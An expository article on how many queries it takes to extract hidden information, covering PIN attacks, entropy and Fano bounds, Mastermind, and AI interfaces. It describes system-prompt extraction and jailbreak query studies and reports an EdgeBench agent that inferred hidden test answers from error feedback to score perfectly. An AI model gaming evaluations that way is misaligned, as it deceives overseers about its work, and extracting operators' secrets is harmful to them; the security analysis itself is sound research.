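# Extracting hidden information from AI systems with a limited number of queries

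## Hidden targets, restricted interfaces and query budgets

Many AI systems contain, or are tested against, information that someone has decided to withhold. A company that sells access to a language model keeps the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) private. A business that builds an assistant on that model writes private instructions into its prompt. The organisers of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, keep the answers on their own server. Outsiders can still send inputs and see the responses, and each response gives them a little evidence about the hidden information. The question is how many responses they need to reconstruct it.

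The question of how many queries it takes to uncover hidden information is older than AI. It comes up in codebreaking, the theory of machine learning and parlour games such as Twenty Questions. Much of the mathematics comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the form of the answers, as the example of a bank PIN shows.

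### A four-digit PIN behind three devices

A four-digit PIN is one of 10,000 numbers, from 0000 to 9999. Suppose the bank picked it at random, and someone tries to find it by typing guesses into a device.

If the device returns only "right" or "wrong", a wrong guess rules out only that number and leaves the rest equally likely, so the order of guessing doesn't matter. The search takes about 5,000 guesses on average and 9,999 at worst, since the last remaining number needs no test.

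If the device instead returns "higher" when the PIN is above the guess and "not higher" otherwise, a first guess of 4999 leaves 5,000 candidates either way. The second guess leaves 2,500, the third 1,250, and after 14 guesses only one is left.

A third device marks each position where the guessed digit is correct. The nine guesses 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888 are enough to find the PIN. The guess 0000 shows every position that holds a 0, 1111 shows every position that holds a 1, and a position that is never marked must hold a 9.

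*Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) examines the tamper-resistant modules that banks used to check PINs. The designers meant a module to give a yes-or-no answer to a trial PIN, so a corrupt programmer inside the bank would need about 5,000 tries per account on average. But each request also included a small conversion table that the module used to work out the PIN, and many modules accepted any table the caller supplied. By changing the table, a programmer could use the same yes-or-no answers to test large groups of PINs at once, for instance by checking whether the digit 7 occurs anywhere in the PIN. This reduced the average to about 15 tries.

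### The basic terms

The *hidden target* is the withheld information to be recovered, which may be a number, a text, a function, a set of labels or a model's parameters. The *interface* is the rule that determines which inputs are allowed and what each one returns. A *query* is one input sent through the interface together with its answer, and a *transcript* is the full record of queries and answers in one attempt. Bond and Zieliński print a 13-query transcript for the PIN 3491. The candidates drop from 10,000 to 4,096 after the first answer and to 1,695 after the second, and two remain before the last query.

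The *query budget* is the largest number of queries allowed. A cash machine that allows three guesses at a four-digit PIN sets a budget of three, which gives a thief with a stolen card 3 chances in 10,000. A budget means little unless it is clear which queries count towards it. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, count every evaluation of the model under attack but put no limit on the computing done between queries. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) study attacks that extract a secret from a model's prompt. They let the attacker practise on the public version of the model with made-up secrets, and count those queries separately from the ones sent to the deployment that holds the real secret. An operator who limits only queries to the deployment may face an attacker who has already done most of the work on the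 public version.

*Adaptive queries* are queries chosen based on earlier answers. The nine guesses from 0000 to 8888 are not adaptive, because the guesser could write them all down in advance. The halving search needs few guesses only because it is adaptive. Someone who had to submit every guess in advance would need 9,999 of them at the "higher" device, because only the guess 4271 distinguishes a PIN of 4271 from a PIN of 4272, and every other pair of consecutive PINs likewise needs its own guess. Adaptivity also helps against language models. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) compared attacks on seven models and found that methods that revised each prompt after seeing the replies needed far fewer queries than methods that only paraphrased a prepared list.

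*Exact recovery* means getting the target itself, and *approximate recovery* means getting something close enough by a stated measure. With the "higher" device, seven guesses narrow the PIN to a run of at most 79 numbers, and finding the exact PIN takes twice as many guesses. A cash machine requires the exact PIN, but for many targets an approximate answer is enough. Kaneko and Baldwin count a hidden text as recovered once the attacker's version scores 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap on which a perfect copy scores 1. Hwang and Seok study backdoors, which are planted patterns that make an image classifier return a label the attacker chose. Their investigator succeeds by finding any pattern that triggers the backdoor often enough, whether or not it is the planted one. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success.

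### Lower bounds and methods that work

The *query complexity* of a target is the smallest number of queries with which some strategy can recover it to a stated accuracy. Any method that works gives an upper bound. The halving search finds the PIN in 14 queries, so the query complexity is at most 14. A *lower bound* is a proof that no strategy, known or unknown, can succeed with fewer than a stated number of queries. With the "higher" device, 13 two-way answers can come out in only 8,192 different ways, which is too few to tell 10,000 PINs apart. So 13 queries are not always enough, and the query complexity is exactly 14.

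Known attacks often need more queries than the proven minimum. For the banks' modules, a similar argument shows that any scheme of yes-or-no questions needs at least 13 queries on average. Bond and Zieliński's attack averages about 15. Focardi and Luccio, who recast the attack as a game of Mastermind (guessing a hidden colour code) with true-or-false answers, list 16.145 as the average they improved on. The two averages may rest on different assumptions about which PINs are common. Both describe particular strategies and don't rule out a better one.

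A failed attack does not establish a lower bound on the number of queries needed. If a team uses 1,000 queries on a system and recovers nothing, the result tells it about its own method, and a different method might need only 20. Similarly, a bank that had watched someone try PINs one after another would have wrongly concluded that finding a PIN typically takes 5,000 queries.

### Entropy and mutual information

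*Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a target. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ N, the number of times they must be halved to leave one. For the PIN, that is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, with each digit contributing about 3.32. When some possibilities are more likely than others, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each. This sum is always lower than the entropy of the same number of equally likely possibilities.

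Entropy therefore depends on what the asker already knows. For someone who knows that the PIN is a birthday, written as day and month, the same PIN has at most 366 possible values, or about 8.5 bits of entropy.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which observing one variable lowers the entropy of another. The mutual information between an answer and a hidden target is the *leakage per query*. On the first guess at the "right or wrong" device, the answer is "wrong" with probability 0.9999, which leaves 9,999 candidates and 13.2876 bits of uncertainty. It is "right" with probability 0.0001, which leaves no uncertainty. Uncertainty therefore falls on average from 13.2877 bits to 13.2862, a leakage of about 0.0015 bits. The same calculation gives very different results for the other two devices.

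| What the device returns | Information in the first answer | Guesses needed at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.0015 bits | 9,999 |
| Higher or not | 1 bit | 14 |
| Which digits are right | 1.9 bits | 9 |

Dividing 13.3 by the middle column gives only a rough count, because later answers carry different amounts of information from the first. An answer with two possible values can carry at most 1 bit on average, whatever the asker already knows. This maximum is the interface's *channel capacity*, and it is the same for the first two devices. Answers from the "right or wrong" device carry far less than this until only a handful of candidates remain, because its user cannot ask a question that splits a large set of candidates evenly.

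The same quantities can give an upper bound on the expected number of queries. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) studies how to find a hidden program by choosing inputs and reading the outputs. It proves that the expected number of queries is at most H/γ, where H is the entropy of the target at the start and γ is an amount of information that the best available query is guaranteed to provide in every round, even if it returns the likeliest, and therefore least informative, answer. This bound can be far above the number of queries actually needed. For the halving search, the worst round comes when three candidates remain. The likelier answer then has probability 2/3 and provides 0.585 bits, so the bound is about 23 queries, while the true figure is 14. For the "right or wrong" device, the same formula gives about 92,000, which is correct but not useful, since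 plain guessing never takes more than 9,999.

### What the interfaces of AI systems return

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the logarithm of that probability is called a *log-probability*. An interface that returns every token's log-probability is the most revealing kind in ordinary use, because each answer contains many thousands of precise values.

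Some interfaces return only a few log-probabilities. OpenAI's has let callers request them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though not for every model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error returned by some GPT-5 models: log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

Without log-probabilities, the caller sees only *sampled text*, the tokens the model happened to pick. OpenAI's current guide to its reasoning models describes such an interface, which returns the finished text but hides the raw reasoning behind it. The response also includes a count of the hidden reasoning tokens, so the caller gets slightly more than text.

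Kaneko and Baldwin roughly quantified these differences for three kinds of attack, including recovery of a hidden system prompt (the operator's private instructions to the model). An attack using only the text of the answer took about a thousand queries. Adding the model's numerical scores for the tokens cut that to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen, so visible reasoning also belongs near the top of the order.

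Interfaces that return a single *label*, such as the class an image classifier assigns to a picture, come further down, followed by interfaces that return a *score* for submitted work. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents work on one task for 12 hours or more, keeps its hidden tests on a separate server. Depending on the task, the server responds to a submitted solution with a pass rate, a score, a verdict on each test or more detailed diagnostics. It also limits the number of submissions and enforces a waiting time between them.

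The least informative interfaces return only pass or fail. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write server software, gives them a checking tool they can call a limited number of times. The tool reports failure without revealing which test failed or what it required. In one run, an agent submitted its work after its ninth failure, even though it had calls left.

Part of this order is proven, and the rest is a rule of thumb. Hwang and Seok point out that an asker who gets a full label can ignore everything except whether it was the label being looked for, so label answers never require more queries than pass-or-fail answers to the same question. The same reasoning applies whenever the poorer answer can be worked out from the richer one, as the top 20 log-probabilities can from the full list. It does not apply to a comparison of labels with scores. A score with six decimal places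 may reveal more than a label with two possible values, and a score for each test reveals more than one average over all of them.

### The two places an AI system can occupy

An AI system can itself hold the secret. Fairoze and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to protect a four-digit number in its prompt, sent it ordinary requests unrelated to the number, and recovered all four digits from the replies in 82% of cases.

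An AI system can also be the one making the queries. During the development of *EdgeBench*, an agent was supposed to predict the flow of a fluid. Instead, it used the error reported for each test case to work out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. Its table of those answers scored a perfect 1.000, while the best physics-based attempt had reached 0.165.

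## How much information each answer can carry

An asker can base its conclusions only on the answers it receives. If only a few sequences of answers are possible, the asker can reach only a few different conclusions, and if there are more targets than conclusions, any strategy must miss some of them.

### The counting bound

Suppose the target is one of K equally likely possibilities, each answer takes one of A values, and the asker guesses the target after N queries. Suppose also that the interface has no noise and that the asker follows a fixed plan, in which the earlier answers determine each query and the final guess. At most Aᴺ different sequences of answers can occur, so the plan can name at most Aᴺ different targets. Each target has probability 1/K, so the chance of naming the right one is at most Aᴺ/K.

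Randomness doesn't raise this limit. An asker who flips coins is choosing among fixed plans, and the average result over several plans can't be better than the best one. If the interface adds noise that is independent of the target, the same count applies to every possible draw of the noise. The limit holds however much computing power the asker has.

A 128-bit encryption key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. After 100 yes-or-no answers, the chance of guessing it correctly is at most 2¹⁰⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻²⁸, or about 1 in 268 million. Each further answer at most doubles that chance, so reaching a 50% chance takes at least 127 queries. For the four-digit PIN and the "higher" device, 13 queries give at most an 8,192 in 10,000 chance of success, which the halving search achieves. Other interfaces fall far short of the bound, for reasons that depend on the form of their answers.

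When some targets are more likely than others, the probability of the most likely one replaces 1/K. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) uses a measure called multiplicative leakage, which is the chance of guessing the secret after an observation divided by the chance before it. N answers can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most Aᴺ. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a password, whatever its length, might become certain of it after ten yes-or-no answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

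A must count every response the asker can tell apart, including error messages and refusals, so it is easy to set too low. Suppose an interface returns yes or no together with a count of hidden reasoning tokens, and the count can take 1,000 values. Then A is 2,000, and the minimum number of queries needed to recover a 128-bit key falls from 128 to 12, though 12 could be enough only if the count depends on the key. The bound hardly restricts free-text replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible eight-token replies, which is more than the number of 128-bit keys, so one reply could carry the whole key.

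### Fano's inequality

Counting gives a noisy answer the same weight as a reliable one. A bound that accounts for noise has to track the asker's uncertainty in bits, usually with Fano's inequality.

Suppose the asker's final guess is wrong with probability ε. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the inequality by resolving the remaining uncertainty in two steps. Learning whether the guess is right resolves at most 1 bit. If the guess is wrong, at most log₂ K bits remain. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K bits on average. The asker started with log₂ K bits of uncertainty, so the answers must have supplied at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits.

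Now let C be the channel capacity. N answers supply at most N × C bits, which gives

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / C.

For a 128-bit key, reliable yes-or-no answers and a 1% error rate, this bound is 126 queries. The counting bound is 128, which is nearly the same.

The two limits differ widely when an asker stops early. After 100 yes-or-no answers, Fano's inequality allows a success rate of up to 79%, while counting allows only 1 in 268 million. Both limits are correct, but Fano's is looser because it uses only the average amount of information. It must also hold for an interface that reveals the whole key 78% of the time and nothing otherwise, which also supplies 100 bits on average. Counting gives the better limit when answers are reliable and have few possible values.

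For a target with only two possible values, the formula above gives a negative number, so it is useless. Scarlett and Cevher recommend a sharper version for that case, in which the answers must supply at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For an error rate of 1%, the minimum is 0.92 bits.

They also cover approximate recovery. If M is the largest number of targets that count as close enough to a single guess, K/M replaces K. For the PIN, accepting any run of 79 numbers that contains it leaves about 127 regions (10,000/79) to tell apart. That takes 7 bits, which matches the seven guesses the halving search needs.

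### Noisy answers

If an interface answers any yes-or-no question about the target but is right only 60% of the time, the reply to a question that splits the possibilities evenly is equally likely to be yes or no, so it has 1 bit of entropy. Of that, h(0.4) = 0.971 bits is noise, because even someone who knew the target couldn't predict whether the reply would be right. The remaining 0.029 bits are the capacity, so one reliable answer carries as much information as about 34 of these.

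Settling a single bit takes more than 34 answers, though. The obvious method is to repeat the question and take the majority answer. After n repeats, the number of correct answers has a mean of 0.6n and a standard deviation of √(0.24n). The majority is wrong when that number falls below 0.5n. To keep the risk of this at 1%, the mean must be about 2.33 standard deviations above 0.5n, which gives n ≈ 130. For the same risk, the one-bit version of Fano's inequality gives a minimum of only 32 answers.

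An asker who can stop at any time needs fewer queries on average than one who repeats the question a fixed number of times. Each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a lead of 12 replies gives odds of about 130 to 1. Stopping as soon as either answer leads by 12 takes about 59 queries on average and keeps the chance of error below 1%. This is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

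Extra certainty takes comparatively few repeats. Cutting the error of the majority vote from 1% to 0.1% takes about 100 more repeats, and cutting it to 0.01% takes about another 100. The number of repeats therefore grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, by Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, proves that a broad family of privacy measures also deteriorates exponentially as someone sees more independent noisy answers about a secret. The rate depends on the pair of secrets whose answers are hardest to tell apart. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives a formula, accurate up to constant factors, for the number of samples needed to choose between two hypotheses. It also covers cases where one hypothesis starts out more likely or one kind of mistake matters more.

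All of this assumes that each reply has fresh noise. If an interface stores its reply and returns it whenever the same question is asked, repeating the question reveals nothing new.

When the target is long, an asker can use noisy answers much more efficiently by choosing each question in light of all the replies so far. Settling a 128-bit key one bit at a time by majority vote would take about 350 repeats per bit to keep the overall error at 1%, or about 45,000 queries in all. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) reports the known result that, for a large number of possibilities K, about log₂ K / C queries on average are both necessary and sufficient to make the error vanish, which is about 4,400 for the key. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the result to interfaces that err more often in one direction than the other.

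*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) separates the cost of finding the target from the cost of being sure of it. If each reply is wrong with probability p, the lower bound for large K is the sum of two terms:

(1 − ε) log₂ K / C + 2 log₂(1/ε) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

If the key is 128 bits long, replies are right 60% of the time, and the error limit is 1%, the first term is about 4,360 and the second is about 114. A longer key raises only the first term, while a stricter error limit mainly raises the second.

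### A proposed law for language models

Kaneko and Baldwin propose a bound of this kind for attacks on language models. They describe an attack as an attempt to learn a target T from what the model reveals, and write I for the information that one response gives about T. Their Theorem 1 states that any attack with an error rate of at most ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries. The formula does not include the number of possible targets.

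Kaneko and Baldwin tested attacks on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacker tried to recover a system prompt, get the model to produce harmful content that it should refuse (a jailbreak), or restore articles that the model had been trained to forget. The attacker saw the answer alone, or the answer with log-probabilities, the model's reasoning, or both. Each attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

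The previous section described a drop from about a thousand queries to a few dozen. That result comes from a direct comparison of attacks under these conditions, so it does not depend on the theorem being right.

Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against their estimate of I, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For attacks that adapted to earlier responses, the average slope for each model lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that only paraphrased prepared requests, the slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26. Making the models' output less random lowered the leakage and raised the number of queries, but the slope stayed near −1.

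The paper reports that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, but its table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual threshold of 0.05. This matters little because the table shows only the smallest p-value from several tasks for each model, and chance alone would produce about one value below 0.05 in the roughly twenty tests.

A more serious limitation is that the slope tests only the formula's denominator. It supports the claim that the number of queries is inversely proportional to I, but any numerator that stays constant across the points would give the same slope. The regressions therefore can't show whether the numerator should be log(1/ε), as in the theorem, or log K, as in Fano's bound.

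For these plots, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how much a response reveals about whether the attack succeeded, rather than about the secret itself. An attack either succeeds or fails, so this quantity can't exceed 1 bit, while a hidden prompt may contain hundreds of bits. A response that reproduces half the prompt reveals a lot about it but still counts as a failure under their 0.80 threshold for text overlap. The estimates also come from a trained neural network, which adds errors. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the Abu Dhabi university where both authors work, acknowledges that the estimates are approximations.

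### Testing the theorem on a single bit

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the secret is one random bit and the interface returns it on request, without noise. One answer carries 1 bit, so I = 1, and a single query recovers the secret with no chance of error. But the theorem requires at least log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 queries, which means seven, for an error rate of 1%, and 20 for an error rate of one in a million.

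The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Write H for the entropy of the target at the start. The proof begins with the correct observation that the uncertainty left at the end is at least H minus the information in the answers. It then limits that information to N × I, and takes the leftover uncertainty to be less than log₂(1/ε). From these statements Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that N × I ≥ log₂(1/ε). What actually follows is

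N × I > H − log₂(1/ε).

The term log₂(1/ε) should be subtracted on the right-hand side, because tolerating some leftover uncertainty makes the task easier. For the one-bit secret and an error of 1%, the right-hand side is 1 − 6.6 = −5.6, which rules out nothing. The stated conclusion would follow only if H were at least twice log₂(1/ε).

The limit on leftover uncertainty also fails for long targets. If a guess at a random 1,000-bit text is wrong 1% of the time, and a wrong guess gives no clue to the right text, about 10 bits of uncertainty remain on average, which is more than the limit of 6.6 bits.

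The theorem also fails when the answers are noisy, as those of real language models arguably always are. For a one-bit secret, answers that are right 60% of the time, and an error rate of 1%, the theorem's lower bound is 229 queries, but the majority vote needs about 130 and the sequential test averages 59.

The table compares the formula with the correct bound for an error rate of 1%, along with the cost of methods that work.

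| Secret and answers | Kaneko and Baldwin's formula | Fano's bound with capacity | A method that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, always right | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| One bit, right 60% of the time | 229 | 32 | 59 on average |
| 128-bit key, always right | 7 | 126 | 128 |
| 128-bit key, right 60% of the time | 229 | 4,328 | about 4,400 |

The last figure is the leading term for large K and leaves out smaller corrections.

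For the key, the formula errs in the other direction. Seven queries is a true lower bound but a very weak one, and Kaneko and Baldwin claim more than a lower bound. They state that the number of queries needed is of the order of log(1/ε)/I for every kind of target. They first derive the correct Fano bound for K possibilities, assuming that responses are independent once the target is fixed. They then replace its numerator with the smaller log₂(1/ε), which discards the part that grows with the length of the key. Their argument for continuous targets has a similar gap, because the numerator approaches a constant as ε shrinks instead of growing like log(1/ε).

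### Answers that unlock other answers

The proof would have another flaw even if its last step were corrected. Kaneko and Baldwin define I as the most any query can reveal to someone who has not yet learned anything, but in an adaptive attack, an early answer can make a later one far more revealing.

Consider a system that holds a random 10-bit key and a random 1,000-bit payload. One query returns the key. Another kind of query submits a key, and the system releases the payload only if that key is correct. Two queries are enough to extract both, because the asker can request the key and then submit it, and the second answer reveals 1,000 bits. At the start, however, asking for the key reveals 10 bits, and submitting a guess reveals only about 0.99 bits on average, because only one guess in 1,024 is correct. Using this initial maximum of 10 bits per query in Fano's bound, with a target of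 1,010 bits and an error rate of 1%, incorrectly gives a minimum of 100 queries.

Channel capacity avoids this error because it is a maximum over everything the asker might already know. In this example it is about 1,000 bits, the amount the payload query reveals to someone who holds the key. Recovering 1,010 bits without error therefore takes at least two queries, and two are enough. Scarlett and Cevher warn about the same error. Even if all targets are equally likely at the start, they may not be once the asker has chosen a query based on earlier answers.

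However, capacity can greatly overstate how much an answer reveals, and a more careful calculation sometimes gives a stronger bound. In *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*, Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta (2014) prove a version of Fano's bound in which C only has to limit the leakage from each answer given the transcript so far. This version applies to the average number of queries, so it also covers askers who decide along the way when to stop.

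The main example is a hidden string of random bits. The asker guesses as many bits as they like, in any order, and the interface returns the position of the first mistake or confirms that there is none. A 128-bit string allows 129 possible answers, so counting the answers gives a minimum of only 19 queries. But an answer reveals the guessed bits only up to and including the first mistake. It always reveals the first guessed bit, reveals the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4, and so on, which adds up to less than 2 bits on average. The bits not yet known remain completely random after every answer, so the 2-bit limit holds for every query. At an error rate of 1%, recovery therefore takes at least 63 queries on average.

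This kind of argument requires knowing how the interface works at every stage. If a language model's replies could contain a password to something else, we cannot assume that later replies leak a similar amount of information to the first.

### The parts of the result that hold

Fano's bound holds for adaptive attacks if C, the limit on bits per query, is the channel capacity or another limit that applies after every possible transcript. MBZUAI's article describes safety as a budget, in which the number of queries times the bits per query limits an attacker's progress. That is correct for the total information gained if the bits per query are measured by such a C.

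The logarithmic law also holds for repeated, independent noisy tests between two hypotheses. Kaneko and Baldwin show that, when the two are equally likely, a sequential test needs on average at most log₂(1/ε)/I queries plus a constant. Their proof mislabels the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers as the mutual information, I. The bound still holds because that divergence is always at least twice as large as I. The test therefore needs fewer queries than their formula gives, which is why the one in the table takes 59 instead of 229.

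MBZUAI's article adds that when a model leaks almost no information, the number of queries an attack needs grows like 1/ε. This does not follow from the formula, which grows without limit as I approaches zero. If the answers carry no information about the target, no number of queries will identify it.

The theorem and its proof appear uncorrected in the version of Kaneko and Baldwin's paper published at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, which named the paper a "Spotlight". The abstract on the conference's page for the paper repeats the bound, and the page has no correction notice.

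## Why the form of the answer changes the number of queries

The counting and Fano bounds depend on how much information an answer could carry, not on whether the asker can find a query whose answer carries that much. With some interfaces, no such query exists until the search is nearly over, so the number of queries needed is thousands of times higher than the bound.

### Equality checks

The "right or wrong" PIN device performs an equality check, which tells the asker only whether a guess equals the hidden target. If the target is one of K equally likely values and K is large, the first answer carries close to

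(log₂ K + 1.44)/K bits.

Suppose a secret has a million equally likely values and each query tests one of them, with a yes-or-no answer. The first answer gives about 0.00002 bits of information on average. Counting each answer as a full bit gives a lower bound of 20 queries, but the search takes about 500,000 on average.

The search ends at the first "yes", which can come on any of the N checks or not at all, so there are only N + 1 possible outcomes. The chance of naming the target after N checks is therefore at most (N + 1)/K. Counting all 2ᴺ sequences of N yes-or-no answers would give 2ᴺ/K, which is too high because it includes sequences that can't occur.

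Tests that cover many values at once need far fewer queries. In *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, Bshouty (2017) traces the study of such tests to Robert Dorfman's 1943 work on screening American soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory can mix several soldiers' blood, and the mixture tests positive if any of them is infected. If exactly one of 1,000 soldiers is infected, repeatedly halving the group finds him in 10 tests.

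### Marking the correct positions

More detailed answers sometimes save surprisingly few queries. In the game Permutation Wordle, the hidden target is an ordering of the numbers from 1 to n, and the answer marks every position where the guess is right. *Permutation Wordle* (Kutin, Smithline and Vatter, 2026) proves that every strategy needs at least (n + 1)/2 guesses on average, which is 50.5 for 100 numbers. The worst case is n guesses. An ordering of 100 numbers has about 525 bits of entropy, so six answers would be enough if each could carry 100 bits, one for each position.

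A first guess is right in only one position on average, so its answer carries about 8 bits. The best strategy keeps every correct number in place and moves the others one step to the right, wrapping the last one round to the front. For four numbers, this strategy solves one of the 24 orderings on the first guess, 11 on the second, 11 on the third and one on the fourth.

To prove that no strategy does better than this, Kutin and colleagues count the possible transcripts. They assign a polynomial to each transcript and show that these polynomials are linearly independent, so there can't be more transcripts than the dimension of the space the polynomials lie in. For four numbers, there are at most 12 possible transcripts after one answer, so no strategy can solve more than 12 of the 24 orderings within two guesses.

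### Counting the correct positions in Mastermind

In one version of Mastermind, the code has n positions and n possible colours, colours may repeat, and each answer gives only the number of correct positions. There are nⁿ codes, so the entropy is n log₂ n bits. An answer has n + 1 possible values and carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits, so the minimum is about n guesses. For n = 100, the code has 664 bits, an answer carries at most 6.66 bits, and the minimum is 100 guesses.

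The first answer carries far less than 6.66 bits. The score is nearly always between 0 and 3, so it carries about 1.9 bits, however large n is. If every answer gave so little information, finding a code with 100 positions would take about 350 guesses, and the total would grow like n log n. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson and Su, 2022) describes a "bootstrapping paradox", in which the asker needs to know something about the code to design a guess with an informative answer.

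In 1983 Vašek Chvátal gave a method that needs at most a fixed multiple of n log n guesses, or order n log n. In 2016 Doerr and colleagues reduced this to order n log log n. Nobody had proved that more than order n guesses were necessary, and almost 40 years after Chvátal's paper, Martinsson and Su found a method that needs only order n.

The method starts with random guesses until one scores zero, which takes at most four tries on average. Every entry in that guess is wrong, so the asker can use those entries as blanks. The asker then finds n guesses that each have exactly one correct position, with no two sharing a colour in the same position. Finding each one takes fewer than three random tries on average. Treating each of these guesses as a new "colour" turns the code into an ordering in which every new colour appears exactly once.

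The asker can now locate a colour by repeatedly halving the set of positions where it could be. A guess with that colour throughout the left half and blanks elsewhere scores 1 if the colour belongs in that half and 0 if it doesn't. Locating one colour at a time this way takes about n log₂ n guesses. To use fewer, the asker has to combine several questions in one guess and then separate the results.

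A puzzle about weighing counterfeit coins shows how two answers can determine three unknowns. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1. One query returns a + b + c, and another returns a − b, which the asker can get by subtracting the scores of two guesses. If a − b is 1 or −1, it determines both a and b, and the total then gives c. If a − b is 0, then a + b is either 0 or 2, so totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 each match only one combination. Larger versions of this construction save more queries. If the asker could combine all n log₂ n halving questions freely, on the order of n guesses would be enough.

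Two restrictions prevent this. Colours with overlapping ranges can't occupy the same positions in one guess, and the asker can't ask which quarter contains a colour before knowing which half does. Finding every colour's half, then every colour's quarter, and so on takes order n log log n guesses. Martinsson and Su instead use order n guesses to narrow the ranges until many colours fit side by side. They then combine questions about ranges of different sizes, which takes another order n guesses. Because the first guesses are random, the total holds only with high probability.

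With n positions and k colours, the number of guesses needed is of order n log k / log n + k. The k term arises because most guesses score nothing when there are many colours, as in an equality check. If the answer also counts correct colours in the wrong positions, as in the board game, this term falls to k/n, because one guess can test n colours at once. A benchmark that reports how many submitted labels are correct gives a similar kind of score, which a later section covers.

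### Fixed guesses and small changes

Mastermind also shows the advantage of adaptive queries. If the asker must write down every guess in advance, each guess has about one correct position on average against a random code and provides only about 1.9 bits, whatever the list. A fixed list for n = 100 therefore needs at least about 350 guesses, and in general the number grows like n log n. Adaptive guesses need only order n, so their advantage grows with n, although the constant factor in Martinsson and Su's result may be large enough that the advantage doesn't show when n is small.

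With only two colours, a guess is right in about half the positions and its score is informative from the start. A fixed list of about 2n/log₂ n guesses is then enough. Nobody knows whether adaptive guesses can improve on the factor of 2.

Limiting how much guesses may change can increase the number of queries much more. *Price of Locality in Permutation Mastermind* (Subercaseaux, 2026) studies a TikTok game in which players guess a hidden order of coloured bottles and learn how many are in the right place. Players often swap just two bottles between guesses. The paper proves that if at most k positions change each time, players need at least (n² − 3n)/(2k) guesses in the worst case. For 100 bottles and one swap at a time (k = 2), that is 2,425 guesses. Without this limit, order n log n guesses are enough.

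### Learning a rule from chosen points

The hidden target may also be a rule that labels each input "yes" or "no". In a *membership query*, the asker chooses an input and receives its label. The number of queries needed depends on the kind of rule and on which inputs the asker may choose.

If the answer is "yes" above a hidden threshold between 0 and 1 and "no" below it, halving the remaining range with each query finds the threshold to accuracy ε in about log₂(1/ε) queries. Ten queries locate it to within one part in 1,000. If the answer is instead "yes" only inside a hidden interval, that interval may contain just one of n evenly spaced points. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) notes that finding this point takes on the order of n queries, since each query only checks whether one point is the right one.

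A linear classifier in two dimensions draws a straight line and labels everything on one side of it "yes". If the line crosses a square, the corners can't all have the same label. The asker can query the four corners, pick the two edges whose ends have different labels, and repeatedly halve each edge to find where the line crosses it. Finding both crossings to within a thousandth of an edge's length takes 24 queries, including the four corners. Wang and Dughmi report that, for any distribution of inputs, the number of queries needed to reach error ε grows only like log(1/ε).

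This speed is possible only if the asker can choose any point to query. If the asker is limited to n fixed points on a circle, finding a single "yes" again takes on the order of n queries, because a line can separate any one of the points from all the others.

Inputs made of yes-or-no features also prevent halving, because there are no points in between. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of 30 features a weight of 1 or −1, and outputs "yes" if the total weight of the features present reaches a threshold. If the threshold equals the number of positive weights, only one of the 2³⁰ possible inputs reaches it. Finding that input can take over a billion queries, although fewer than 60 bits can describe the rule. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (2014) cites a lower bound of nearly 2ⁿ queries for n features with weights of −1, 0 and 1. For whole-number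 weights from 0 to t, it gives a method whose number of queries grows only as a power of n for any fixed t.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result leads to another test or a final label. A tree that outputs "yes" only when 20 binary features have particular values needs just 21 end points. But even someone who knows which 20 features matter may have to try all 1,048,576 combinations to find the one that produces "yes".

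### Counterfactual answers

A *counterfactual answer* gives the nearest input that would have received a different result. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been €2,000 higher. Companies give these answers to explain automated decisions, but the answers also reveal where the model's decision boundaries are.

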